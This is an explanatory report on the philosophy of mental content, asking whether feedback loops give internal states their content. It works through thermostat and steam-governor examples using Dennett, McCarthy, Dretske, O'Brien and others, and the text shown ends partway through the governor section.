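# Whether feedback loops with the world give internal states their content

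## What it is for an internal state to be about something

The theory of content is the part of philosophy that studies how a state inside a person, an animal or a machine can be about something outside it. The modern problem goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 identified this aboutness as a peculiar feature of thoughts. A person can think of a mountain on another continent, or of one that does not exist. Words are less puzzling because they can get their meaning from the people who use them. The word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats. But thoughts cannot all get their meaning from further thoughts, because, as Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the chain would never end. At least some inner states must be connected to the world without an outside interpreter. That connection is called grounding, and one candidate for it is feedback,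 in which the system's actions change the world and those changes affect the system in turn.

Suppose Joan looks into her garden at dusk and mistakes a small fox for a cat (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, 2004). The internal state is some pattern of activity in her brain. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for a condition that may or may not represent anything. The state's content is what it is about, which determines what would make it correct or incorrect. Joan's state has the content that a cat is present, and it misrepresents because there is no cat.

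Misrepresentation matters because it explains failures. A man who believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is will reach the platform about fifteen minutes after his train has left, and his false belief explains why he misses it and how late he is. Misrepresentation is also the most puzzling part of the subject. Joan's brain would process the same pattern in the same way whether a cat or a fox stood on the lawn, so the difference between being right and wrong lies wholly outside her.

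### Why covariation is not enough

A first answer is that Joan's state is about cats because cats cause it. Two things covary when they normally change together, so that a certain state of one makes a certain state of the other more probable. Let B be the occurrence of Joan's brain state and X the presence of a cat. B carries information about X in this sense when Pr(X | B) > Pr(X), that is, when a cat is more likely to be present given the brain state than in general.

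Covariation of this kind is common. Baker and colleagues give the examples of heart rate, which covaries with excitement, and green leaves, which covary with past sunlight, but few people would call a leaf a thought about the sun. Covariation is also symmetric. If smoke raises the probability of fire, fire raises the probability of smoke, so a theory based on covariation alone would make causes represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes. In large artificial neural networks, some correlations also arise by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and outside properties grows with the size of the model.

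Explaining content by covariation also rules out mistakes. If a state represents whatever causes it, then as soon as a small fox causes Joan's state, the state's content becomes "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right after all. The same goes for every other apparent error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. Baker and colleagues make a related point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the error can't be due to a lack of information.

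The distality problem is to explain why an internal state is about a distant cause rather than a nearer one. When Joan sees a cat, the cat reflects light, the light forms a pattern on her retina, and the pattern sets off a state in her brain. That state covaries with every link in this chain, usually more tightly with the nearer ones, yet it is about the cat and not her retina.

An invented case shows why it is hard to solve both problems with a cleverer use of probabilities. Suppose Joan meets 100 cats and 100 small foxes at dusk, and 80 of the cats and 20 of the foxes produce a cat-like pattern on her retina. The pattern triggers the brain state nine times in ten, and nothing else triggers it. The state then occurs 90 times, 72 of them with a cat.

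| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given the state | Probability of the state, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 80% | 72% |
| A cat or a small fox | 100% | 45% |
| A cat-like pattern on the retina | 100% | 90% |

A rule that picks the candidate most probable given the state (the middle column) ranks "a cat or a small fox" above "a cat", because an "or" statement can never be less probable than one of its parts. A rule that picks the candidate which makes the state most probable (the last column) ranks "a cat" above "a cat or a small fox", 72 to 45, but ranks the retinal pattern above both. This happens generally, because the cat affects the brain only through the retinal pattern, and some of its influence is lost on the way.

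In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can solve both. They did find another, odd measure that compares squared probabilities and passes both tests. However, it fails once they add the natural assumption that each of the two causes makes the state more likely, and they do not propose it as the right theory. Their result does not rule out a purely probabilistic theory, but it gives a strong reason to look for something beyond causes and probabilities.

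Both problems are forms of indeterminacy, in which the facts meant to fix a state's content fit several contents equally well. A third form arises even when only one object is in view and Joan makes no mistake. The cat on the lawn is also a furry animal and a medium-sized physical thing, and Joan's state covaries with all three. A theory need not remove all indeterminacy. Shea holds that contents should be as determinate as they need to be to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails.

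### Feedback loops

So far, causation has run only from the world to the state. With feedback, the state also affects the world. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online control textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more changing systems connected so that each influences the other. In this report, a system is in a feedback loop with the world when its output changes the world and that change returns to the system as input.

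A thermostat shows the parts of a feedback loop. Its sensor measures the temperature of the room. The set-point is the chosen temperature, say 20 °C, and the error is the set-point minus the measured temperature. A controller turns the error into a command, and the output is what the heater does in response. Disturbances are outside influences that would change the temperature if unopposed. The University of Illinois lecture notes for *ECE 486 Control Systems* list opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house. A heater on a timer follows a fixed schedule whatever the conditions in the room. Because a feedback loop acts on the error, it can compensate for disturbances its designer never foresaw, according to IEEE's *Feedback control*.

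The arithmetic is short. Let T be the room's temperature, R the set-point, and D the temperature the room would have with the heating off. Suppose the heater adds K degrees of warmth for every degree of error. Then, once things have settled,

T = D + K(R − T), which rearranges to T = (K × R + D) / (1 + K).

With K = 9, a set-point of 20 °C and D at 5 °C, the room settles at 18.5 °C. If a cold spell takes D down to −5 °C, the room falls only to 17.5 °C, so a ten-degree disturbance has become a one-degree change. The larger K is, the closer the room comes to the set-point and the less the weather matters. (Real loops also have delays, and a badly tuned one can become unstable.)

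This is why feedback looks promising as a source of content. A thermostat's inner state covaries with many things, but the device acts to hold very few of them steady, which seems to single those few out as candidates for what the state is about. The set-point also provides a standard that the world can fail to meet. But what engineers call "error" is only the gap between the set-point and the room's temperature. If the room is at 15 °C and the set-point is 20 °C, the error is 5 °C, though the thermostat has made no mistake. To misrepresent the temperature, it would need a sensor state with the content "20 °C" while the room was at 15 °C, and whether sensor states have any such content is the matter in dispute.

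Feedback loops through the world work on three time scales, which differ in what the returning effects change. In moment-to-moment control, the effects change what the system does next but not the system itself. A thermostat, for example, turns the heat up and down all winter without any change to how it works.

When a system learns from feedback, the effects of its actions change its own dispositions. The person in prism glasses misses the cup, sees the miss, and after some practice reaches correctly. In Shea's example, someone in an experiment learns to press one key for one picture and another key for a second picture, because those presses have earned points. Not all learning involves a loop through the world. An animal can learn a pattern in what it hears without acting on it or getting any feedback.

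Natural selection is slower still, and in it the effects of behaviour change which systems exist. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects that a harmful chemical is getting more concentrated, then tumbles at random into a new direction. Each tumble is part of moment-to-moment control. Across generations, bacteria that tumbled at the right moments would have left more descendants, which helps explain why bacteria tumble now. Shea adds that tumbling also preserves the disposition to tumble by keeping the individual bacterium alive. He notes that this effect is less specific, since staying alive preserves all of a bacterium's dispositions, whereas selection and learning favour one disposition over its rivals.

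In the two slower loops, the past effects of a behaviour can explain why a system produces it today, which its possible future effects cannot do. Theorists of content have found this useful because it then makes sense to say that the behaviour is *for* the effect that explains it, and that the behaviour has gone wrong when that effect does not occur.

### Making content and revealing it

Even if feedback and content go together, feedback might be part of what gives a state its content, or it might only help an observer find out what content the state has anyway, as a thermometer helps a doctor detect a fever without causing it. Shea draws the general distinction between what gives a representation its content and how anyone can tell what that content is.

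It is easy to confuse the claim that feedback gives a state its content with the claim that feedback is only evidence of that content. Suppose Joan sees a fox, takes it for a cat and puts out a saucer of milk. When the animal barks, she takes the saucer back in. Her correction is good evidence that she had taken the fox for a cat, but it does not follow that the correction helped to give her earlier state its content. If she had glimpsed the fox from a moving train and never learned better, she would have been just as mistaken. A defender of feedback can fairly reply that the content comes from earlier occasions, when Joan or her ancestors acted on states of this kind and the results came back. The two views then disagree about a state that has never been part of any feedback loop. Such a state has no content if feedback makes content, but it may have content that is hard to discover if feedback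 is only evidence. Disturbing a running loop and observing what the system corrects can provide excellent evidence of content on either view, so such an experiment cannot by itself decide between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what gives a state any content at all from the question of what gives it its particular content. Feedback could matter to one question but not the other.

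Theorists fall into four main camps. Interpretationists hold that a state's content is whatever an observer's best interpretation of the system assigns to it. On this view, to use Dennett's comparison in *True Believers*, asking whether someone has a certain belief is more like asking whether they have style than whether they have a virus. On functional views, the best developed of which are called teleosemantics, content depends on what a state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, was selected or trained to do. On structural views, a set of states gets its content by mirroring relations among things in the world, as a map does. Some philosophers deny that systems as simple as thermostats have content at all, because they think causes and covariation already explain everything such systems do.

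Of these, the functional view gives feedback the largest role in determining content, and its critics focus most on indeterminacy. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that when an internal state covaries with several things that occur together in an animal's surroundings, the animal exploits each of those correlations equally, so a theorist who names one of them as the content is choosing the description that gives the neatest explanation. Egan considers this a harmless convenience, a gloss on facts that scientists could state without it. Shea holds that some correlations explain a system's success more directly than others, and that this is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory preferences. If Egan is right, a feedback loop can narrow the candidates for a state's content, but an observer still has to choose among those that remain.

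A thermostat has a single set-point and a single kind of output, so its inner state can be judged against only one job. Most states in brains and in large artificial networks are not like this. Baker and colleagues describe a rat in a maze whose brain carries detailed information about the texture of the walls. The information is useless while the rat is looking for food but becomes useful if it wants to climb out. They conclude that the more readily a system can take up new goals, the harder it is to say what its states represent. Anatomy adds to the difficulty, because many states in the brain act together on behaviour, through connections that run forwards, backwards and sideways. Shea finds no principled way to pick out one part as the user of a given state, whose needs would determine what the state is about.

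General-purpose learning raises a similar difficulty. Someone who has learned to recognise the call of a loon, a water bird, by hearing it often has a new internal state. The learning mechanism's purpose was only to find useful patterns in sound, and that purpose doesn't determine whether the state is about loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound waves. Landau and Keren ask, with large AI models in mind, whether it is coherent to assess a state's content apart from a specific task.

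But having many uses may also help narrow a state's content. If Joan's state leads her to put out milk, shut the birdcage and phone the neighbour whose pet is missing, then "a furry animal" would explain the success of few of these actions, and "a cat" would explain rather more. Extra goals probably narrow a state's content if one outside condition explains success across all of them, and scatter it if not.

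## The room thermostat

An ordinary household thermostat is cruder than the heater in the arithmetic above, whose output grew with the error. It contains a bimetallic strip, two thin metal layers joined face to face. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools far enough, the strip touches an electrical contact and completes a circuit that lights the boiler. As the room warms, the strip curls away and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes how far the strip has to bend to reach it.

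The boiler switches on at a lower temperature than it switches off, which stops it from lighting and going out every few seconds. In what follows, the set-point is 20 °C, and the boiler lights when the sensor falls to 19 °C and goes out when the sensor reaches 21 °C. The internal state is the strip's curvature. The room's temperature changes the curvature, which controls the boiler and so affects the room's temperature in turn. This is one of the simplest feedback loops through the world, and philosophers have argued for more than forty years over whether it gives the strip any content.

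### Dennett's argument

Dennett starts from a method of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his account, a believer is any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. He is an unusual interpretationist because he also holds that whether the method works on a given system is an objective fact, even if no one tries it. The method must also predict something people didn't already know. Describing a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is doesn't do this. With a thermostat, the method predicts a little, namely that the boiler will switch off once the thermostat "believes" the room has reached the desired temperature.

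He begins by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. It can believe that the room is too warm or too cool, that the boiler is on or off, and that lighting the boiler is the way to warm the room. Then he takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could attach the same control mechanism to other inputs and outputs, and it would regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. What remains is a schema: the A is too F or too G, and if the A should be more F, do K. The letters could stand for a great many things.

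Dennett then imagines adding to the device's connections with the world. He gives it an eye that can spot people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He adds some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each internal state now has more sources and more uses, and can serve as a premise for reaching others.

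As the connections multiply, fewer ways of filling in the blanks will fit. Suppose the device's only rule is "when A is low, do K". A room, a tank and a train all fit. Now add a second rule, that A falls faster while B is open. The room and the tank both still fit, since B could be a window or a tap. A third rule, that A falls at a rate proportional to the gap between A and C, fits a room losing heat to the outdoors but not the tank, because water runs out of a tap at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of its depth. But a capacitor discharging through a resistor fits all three rules, if B is a switch that opens a second path for the charge to leak. More rules would exclude the capacitor too, but something more contrived would still fit.

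Dennett accepts this. He thinks that additions of this kind eventually leave one interpretation in practice, though never in principle. He borrows an analogy with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer the coded text, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense.

But internal complexity, however great, does not determine which particular boiler a state is about. Two identical thermostats in neighbouring houses are organised the same way but control different boilers. Dennett says a thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to it. He holds that the same is true of people. If someone instantly moved you to a perfect duplicate of Earth, you would notice nothing, and only your actual surroundings make your present beliefs about the boiler in your own cellar. People differ from thermostats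 in that far fewer substitutions would go unnoticed. A thermostat would work just as well attached to a water tank, but a person's state would change dramatically if they woke up inside one.

He concludes from this that no sharp line separates a simple thermostat from a system that really represents the world. A thermostat's representation could fit many different surroundings, a household robot's could fit fewer, and a person's is so detailed that it fits almost nothing but the actual world.

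Feedback matters less to this argument than the example suggests. The variety of a system's connections narrows down what kind of thing its states concern, and its actual attachment determines which individual they concern. Neither step requires a feedback loop. The inference from "Winnipeg in December" to "cold" depends on incoming information, and the device gets no feedback from Winnipeg's latitude on anything it does. A feedback loop is one good source of rich connections, but on Dennett's account a system could in principle get them in other ways.

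### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He gives the thermostat exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also does not need the concept "too cold" to believe that the room is too cold, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

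McCarthy's best evidence is a fault in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs, goals and attempts let him classify the possible faults before anyone opened the casing. He also notes that thermostats differ widely in how they measure and record temperature, while the same three beliefs apply to nearly all of them.

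McCarthy then asks if a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace. He would like to say it does, because saying so would help with the repair. But cutting the wires also breaks the feedback loop, so if he is right, the strip can keep its content when nothing it does affects the room. Someone who thinks that feedback makes content could answer that the strip's content comes from the loop it used to be in, or from the one its maker designed it for. But then the source of content would be history or intention rather than the running loop.

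In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy compares calling a thermostat intentional to admitting the number 1 or 2 to the number system. Nobody would have invented arithmetic for numbers so small, but leaving them out would make the theory worse. He also doubts that having beliefs requires having goals. If he is right, a set-point may be unnecessary for content, and a wall thermometer that controls nothing might have a very small amount of it.

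In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett sets a stricter condition for attributing beliefs. His thermostat closes its switch at 66 °F and opens it at 70 °F, almost the same band as the one used here. That one mechanical generalisation covers everything the device does. Bennett argues that when a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that a story about beliefs and goals would explain, the story is false and we should drop it, however instructive it may be. We should attribute beliefs only when doing so unites cases that no single mechanism unites. An animal that runs, digs, climbs or keeps still to get food, prompted by many different sights and smells, meets this condition. A chameleon would fail it if a simple causal link turned out to connect a fly's position to the movement of the chameleon's tongue.

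McCarthy can reply that no single mechanism covers all thermostats, but this only partly answers Bennett, whose condition applies to one system at a time. Dennett's reply is better because his enriched thermostat meets the condition. It can get information about the cold from a strip, from shivering people or from a map, and can respond by lighting the boiler or sealing a window. Bennett and Dennett therefore agree about the elaborate device. Since Bennett also treats his condition as a matter of degree, they disagree mainly over whether systems at the bottom of the scale have a very small amount of belief or none.

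### Dretske and Maloney on control

Dennett and McCarthy both ask what an observer gains by ascribing content. Fred Dretske wanted content to explain why the device itself is built as it is. His 1988 account, which Stich sets out and criticises in *Building Belief* (1990), combines indication with function. An indicator is a state that would not occur unless some other condition held, as smoke would not occur without fire. It becomes a representation when it acquires the function of indicating that condition. The thermostat's strip indicates the temperature even on a factory shelf, but it acquires the function of doing so only when someone makes it part of a switch.

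Dretske claims that engineers connect the strip to the boiler *because* of what the strip indicates. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains the distinction behind this claim. This evening's cold is the triggering cause of the boiler's lighting, since it bends the strip and closes the switch. The structuring cause is whatever explains why a bent strip lights a boiler rather than ringing a bell or doing nothing. For the thermostat, the structuring cause is an engineer who knew that the strip's curve varies with the temperature. For an animal, Dretske gives the same role to learning by reward, in which an internal state gains control of a movement because the movement is rewarded when the indicated condition holds. So the feedback that matters to his theory lies in the process that set up the connection. The loop that runs through the room every evening is a product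 of that process, but it would be the same loop if the parts had come together by accident.

In 1994, J. Christopher Maloney gave control a more direct role. He proposed that the content of a simple mental representation is what the state both correlates with and helps to control. The correlations may depend on local circumstances and need not be laws of nature. Applied to the thermostat, this excludes candidates such as the weather outside, which correlates at least loosely with the strip's curve but is not affected by the boiler. The temperature of the room meets both conditions, because the curve correlates with it and the boiler raises it.

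Suppose that a builder runs the thermostat's wires to the boiler in the flat next door. The strip's curve still varies with the temperature of its own room, but it now controls the temperature of the neighbour's room. On a strict reading of Maloney's proposal, nothing lies in the overlap, so the state has no content. McCarthy would presumably say that the thermostat still believes its own room is cold, as he says of a thermostat whose wires have been cut.

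An electric blanket described in McCarthy (1983), *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, is designed to work in almost this way. Its control sits near the bed, senses the room's temperature and adjusts the blanket's heat. According to the instructions, a control placed on a radiator will "think" that the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. The blanket presumably does very little to warm the room, so hardly any feedback reaches the control. The manufacturer still described the control as mistaken about the room, and McCarthy thinks the quotation marks around "think" could have been left off. Maloney's proposal could accommodate the blanket if "control" covered actions that suit the room's temperature as well as actions that change it, but then a state could have content without any feedback from the thing it is about.

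### A lamp beside the sensor

A reading lamp now sits on the shelf next to the ordinary, correctly wired thermostat. The lamp warms the sensor by 3 °C but has no noticeable effect on the rest of the room. The boiler still lights when the sensor falls to 19 °C and goes out when it reaches 21 °C, but the room is always 3 °C cooler than the sensor, so it drifts between 16 and 18 °C. On average, the loop holds the sensor at 20 °C while the room settles at 17 °C. A colder night makes the boiler run for longer but changes neither average.

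Suppose the boiler has just gone out, with the sensor at 21 °C and the room at 18 °C, two degrees colder than the family wants. The strip's state is false if its content is that the *room* is too warm, but true if its content is that the *sensor* is too warm. The strip, the wiring and the history of the evening are the same on both readings.

One might hope to settle the matter by finding out which quantity the loop controls. Changes in the weather can't distinguish the room's temperature from the sensor's, because the loop cancels their effects on both. Switching the lamp on and off can. The sensor returns to 20 °C each time, while the room settles at 17 °C with the lamp on and 20 °C with it off. By this test, the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature, and the room stays at 20 °C only when nothing else is warming or cooling the sensor.

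Unfortunately, the same test can also be applied to a damaged thermostat. Suppose someone knocks the thermostat and bends the strip, so that at 22 °C it now has the shape it used to have at 20 °C. The averages are then as follows.

| Lamp | Strip | Shape the loop maintains | Sensor | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Sound | The original "20 °C" shape | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| On | Sound | The original "20 °C" shape | 20 °C | 17 °C |
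| Off | Bent | The original "20 °C" shape | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| On | Bent | The original "20 °C" shape | 22 °C | 19 °C |

Only the strip's shape stays the same in all four rows. If content were whatever a loop holds steady against every disturbance, the strip's state would be about the strip's own shape, and it could hardly ever be wrong. Control was supposed to explain how the state could be about the room rather than the sensor, but under this strict test the distality problem returns, because a loop can correct only for what reaches its sensor.

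Something other than the loop must therefore determine whether the thermostat's state represents the temperature of the room or of the sensor. One candidate is what people use the device for. If a family bought the thermostat to keep warm, it misrepresents the room's temperature. An identical thermostat works perfectly for a gardener who wants to keep a tray of seedlings, under the lamp and right beside the sensor, at 20 °C.

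A more elaborate construction could also determine whether the thermostat's state represents the temperature of the room or of the sensor. The device could have a second thermometer on the far wall and a circuit that compares the two readings and corrects for any lasting difference. With the lamp on, the wall reads 17 °C and the sensor 20 °C. The circuit subtracts three degrees from the sensor's reading, so the boiler runs for longer, and the room rises to 20 °C while the sensor rises to 23 °C. When someone switches the lamp off, the difference disappears and, after a while, so does the correction. With this circuit, the room returns to 20 °C while the sensor's temperature varies.

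This is Dennett's enrichment on a small scale, and it narrows the candidates. It also resembles Peter Schulte's proposal that a perceptual state can be about a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces it and two further conditions are met. (A constancy mechanism keeps a perception stable while the stimulus at the sense organ changes, as when a white page looks white in both sunlight and shade.) In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson objects, among other things, that the core of this proposal is a more restrictive version of a solution Dretske offered in 1986. Even with the second thermometer, the thermostat can still go wrong. If someone puts a lamp beside that one as well, the readings agree and the room goes cold again. A sceptic can always propose that the state is about some combination of the two sensors. Each extra sensor makes that proposal more contrived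 and the room a more natural answer, but none rules the proposal out.

### O'Brien's objection

Dretske wanted the relation that gives a state its content to explain behaviour as well. In *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015), O'Brien uses Dretske's own example, the thermostat, to argue that it cannot. The dispute arises from a conflict between three widely held views: that thoughts cause behaviour because of what they are about, that what they are about depends partly on things outside the brain, and that the brain causes behaviour through its internal properties alone.

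O'Brien points out that the strip is related to the temperature in two ways. Changes in temperature *cause* changes in the strip, and the strip's curves also *correspond* in an orderly way to temperatures, with a greater curve at a higher temperature. He considers each relation without the other to see which one matters. If the strip's curve correlated with the temperature but had no causal link to it, the thermostat would still switch the boiler on and off at the right times. If the temperature heated the strip without changing its shape, the thermostat would be useless. He concludes that structural correspondence explains the device's ability to control the boiler, and that Dretske brought it into his account without acknowledging it.

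Dretske has a fair reply to the second case. The strip's curvature closes the switch, not its warmth. If a strip heats up but keeps its shape, its curvature does not indicate the temperature, so Dretske would not expect it to run a boiler either. The first case is also weaker than it looks. A strip moved by clockwork to follow last year's temperatures might work for a while, but it would fail on the first unseasonable day. A causal link explains why the correspondence continues to hold when conditions change, and the purpose of a feedback loop is to cope with such changes.

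What survives of the objection concerns the dial. For one fixed set-point the strip needs only two shapes, touching and not touching, which is too little structure to mirror anything much. But the owner can turn the dial from 18 to 22 °C, and this works because the strip's curve varies in order across the whole range. The correspondence does explain that ability. (How much a regulator must mirror what it regulates is also the subject of some theorems, which belong with the steam-engine governor.)

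Correspondence also has an indeterminacy problem, since the strip's curves match anything with the same order, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer in another city. O'Brien uses behaviour to exclude such candidates. The domain is whatever the device is disposed to act on, which he takes to be the temperature of the surrounding air, and correspondence then determines which temperature each curve stands for. Anne-Kathrin Koch objected that if dispositions to behave can fix content, correspondence is unnecessary. In *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, O'Brien answers that the dispositions themselves need explaining. A painting makes people think of a woman partly because it looks like one, and a strip gives a thermostat its dispositions because its shape changes with the temperature. He adds that without such a relation, content would only be a result of a system's behaviour and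 never one of its causes, which he thinks Dennett accepts.

The reply to Koch is reasonable, but it does not help with the lamp. The curve that goes with 20 °C at the sensor goes equally well with 17 °C in the room, and the same holds across the scale, because subtracting three from every number leaves the order and spacing unchanged. The device's dispositions don't decide between the two either, because whenever it acts on the room it also acts on the sensor.

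### Error against definite content

Theories based on indication face a dilemma, which Buckner raises against Dretske. Let N be the internal state and F the condition it is supposed to indicate. On a strict definition, N indicates F only if F is always present when N occurs during the period in which N acquires its function, so that Pr(F | N) = 1. The content is then whatever meets this standard, but N can be wrong only later and in different surroundings. Buckner thinks this is unrealistic for animals, which make mistakes while they learn and go on improving for decades. A looser definition, with a probability below 1, allows error from the start, but many conditions then qualify and nothing determines which of them is the content. Godfrey-Smith (1992) had already argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation.

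Even the strict definition can fail to give the thermostat's state a single content. Suppose that the manufacturer tests 1,000 thermostats in a chamber without lamps. The sensor and the chamber are at the same temperature every time, so the strip's state indicates both temperatures perfectly, and the strict definition allows both contents. Now suppose that a lamp was on in ten of the tests. The state still indicates the sensor's temperature perfectly, but it indicates the chamber's correctly in only 99% of the tests. The strict definition now selects the sensor's temperature, so the thermostat in the family's living room has made no mistake. The looser definition still allows "the room is at 20 °C", which makes error possible, but it also allows "the sensor is at 20 °C".

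Dretske's own remedy is to say that a state may indicate many things but represents only the one it has the function of indicating. Stich doubts that function can narrow things down that far. He describes a rat that has learned to press a bar when a light comes on. The rat's internal state indicates that the light is on, that a certain switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich finds nothing in the notion of function that settles which of these the state is supposed to indicate, whereas a thermostat's designer could at least tell us what its state is supposed to indicate.

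In his own forward-looking remedy, Buckner takes a state's content to be whatever a learning system tends to track better over time as it responds to its own failed predictions. A bare thermostat has no content of this kind because it neither predicts nor learns. The version with two thermometers comes closer. It registers a mismatch, adjusts, and then tracks the room more closely, so there is some reason within the device itself to call the earlier state an error about the room. It would still need to make predictions and revise them to count as a learner in Buckner's sense, and he intends his theory for whole animals. But his proposal identifies something that plain control lacks, since the original loop corrects the temperature but never its own reading of it.

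### The designer's content

If the owner's purpose determines whether the thermostat's state is about the room or the sensor, a critic can say that the state's content is not the thermostat's own. Dretske held that the strip gets its function from its designer. This objection is serious for the view that feedback can ground content, because a designer is an outside interpreter whose thoughts about rooms and temperatures already have content.

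Dennett accepts the description of the thermostat and denies that people are different. His example is a coin detector built for American vending machines, which enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Someone ships it to Panama, where standard vending machines for years accepted quarter-balboas as quarters. Once the owner of a Panamanian drinks franchise chooses it to detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state correctly registers a quarter-balboa and is an error when an American quarter causes it, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett holds that natural selection gives our internal states their meaning in roughly the way the owner's choice gives the detector's state its meaning. He also holds that where two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about what the state means.

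Dretske draws the opposite lesson. He grants that the strip has its function only because an engineer assigned it, but holds that animals' internal states acquire their functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. On that view the thermostat is a model of how content works, with the engineer in place of a natural process. Stich's rat is a reason to doubt whether learning, or the natural selection behind a frog's reflexes, can settle what the engineer settles here.

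Despite this charge, the loop still matters even in the thermostat. If an owner relabels the dial "humidity", the strip still does not represent humidity, because its curve does not follow the room's humidity and the boiler does not hold that humidity steady. The causal facts limit what the strip could represent to a few candidates, including its own shape, the sensor's temperature and the room's temperature. The owner's purpose can only determine which of these candidates it represents.

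## The steam-engine governor and the theorems about regulators

A steam engine in a textile mill might drive many looms at once, and it had to turn at a steady rate even though the load changed whenever someone connected another loom. James Watt solved this with the centrifugal governor, which he adapted from windmills. A vertical spindle turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the balls swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so when the engine speeds up, the rising arms partly close the valve and the engine slows down. When it slows down too far, the arms drop and open the valve.

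The steam-engine governor's feedback loop is about as simple as the thermostat's, but it has no dial, and no part of it compares the engine's speed with a target. Philosophers have used the governor to argue that successful control doesn't require representation, while some control theorists have claimed to prove that successful control requires a model.

### Control without a set-point

Textbooks usually describe the governor as holding the engine's speed constant. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, works through its equations and shows that it doesn't. Once the arms have stopped rising or falling, the outward pull on the balls balances gravity, and

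cos θ = g / (l × ω²),

where θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, l is their length, g is the strength of gravity and ω is the speed of the spindle. A heavier load needs more steam, more steam needs lower arms, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. If they settle at 45° under a light load and at 40° under a heavier one, the engine runs about 4% slower under the heavier load. The governor could not work if it removed this difference, because only a change in speed can move the valve.

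An engineer can adjust the machine so that it runs faster or slower, but Weinberger argues that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. A simplified rule for the steam supply helps to show why:

steam = 10 × (100 − speed) + 20.

The rule 10 × (100 − speed) + 20 looks like a controller with a set-point of 100 and a constant extra supply of 20 units. The same rule can also be written as 10 × (102 − speed), which looks like a set-point of 102 with no extra supply. Both versions give the same amount of steam at every speed, so no experiment on the engine could favour one over the other.

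Weinberger compares the governor to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. As the water gets deeper, it drains faster, until the outflow matches the inflow and the depth stops changing. The depth and the outflow affect each other, but we would not expect any part of the bathtub to store a target depth.

Some control in animals is like this too. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a group of neurons deep in the brain that help control hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect how much pain the animal tolerates, how much heat it produces and how much it wants to eat. Byrnes thinks this is clearly feedback control, but that it has a set-point, a comparator and an error signal only in a loose sense.

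In loops like these, any standard that the world can fail to meet has to come from something other than a set-point, such as the loop's purpose. A set-point looked promising as a source of content because it provides such a standard.

### Van Gelder and Bechtel on the arms

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing it, and that minds may work in a similar way. He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, then move the valve and start again. Watt's governor doesn't work through separate steps like these, and van Gelder thought that nothing in it was a representation.

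Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. On his account, a state represents something if it has the function of standing in for that thing for some user. The user here is the valve mechanism.

Van Gelder's first argument is that the notion of representation adds nothing, since ordinary explanations of the governor never mention it. Bechtel answers that these explanations use the idea without the word. An engine's speed cannot push a valve, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could. Anyone explaining the device to a puzzled listener would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

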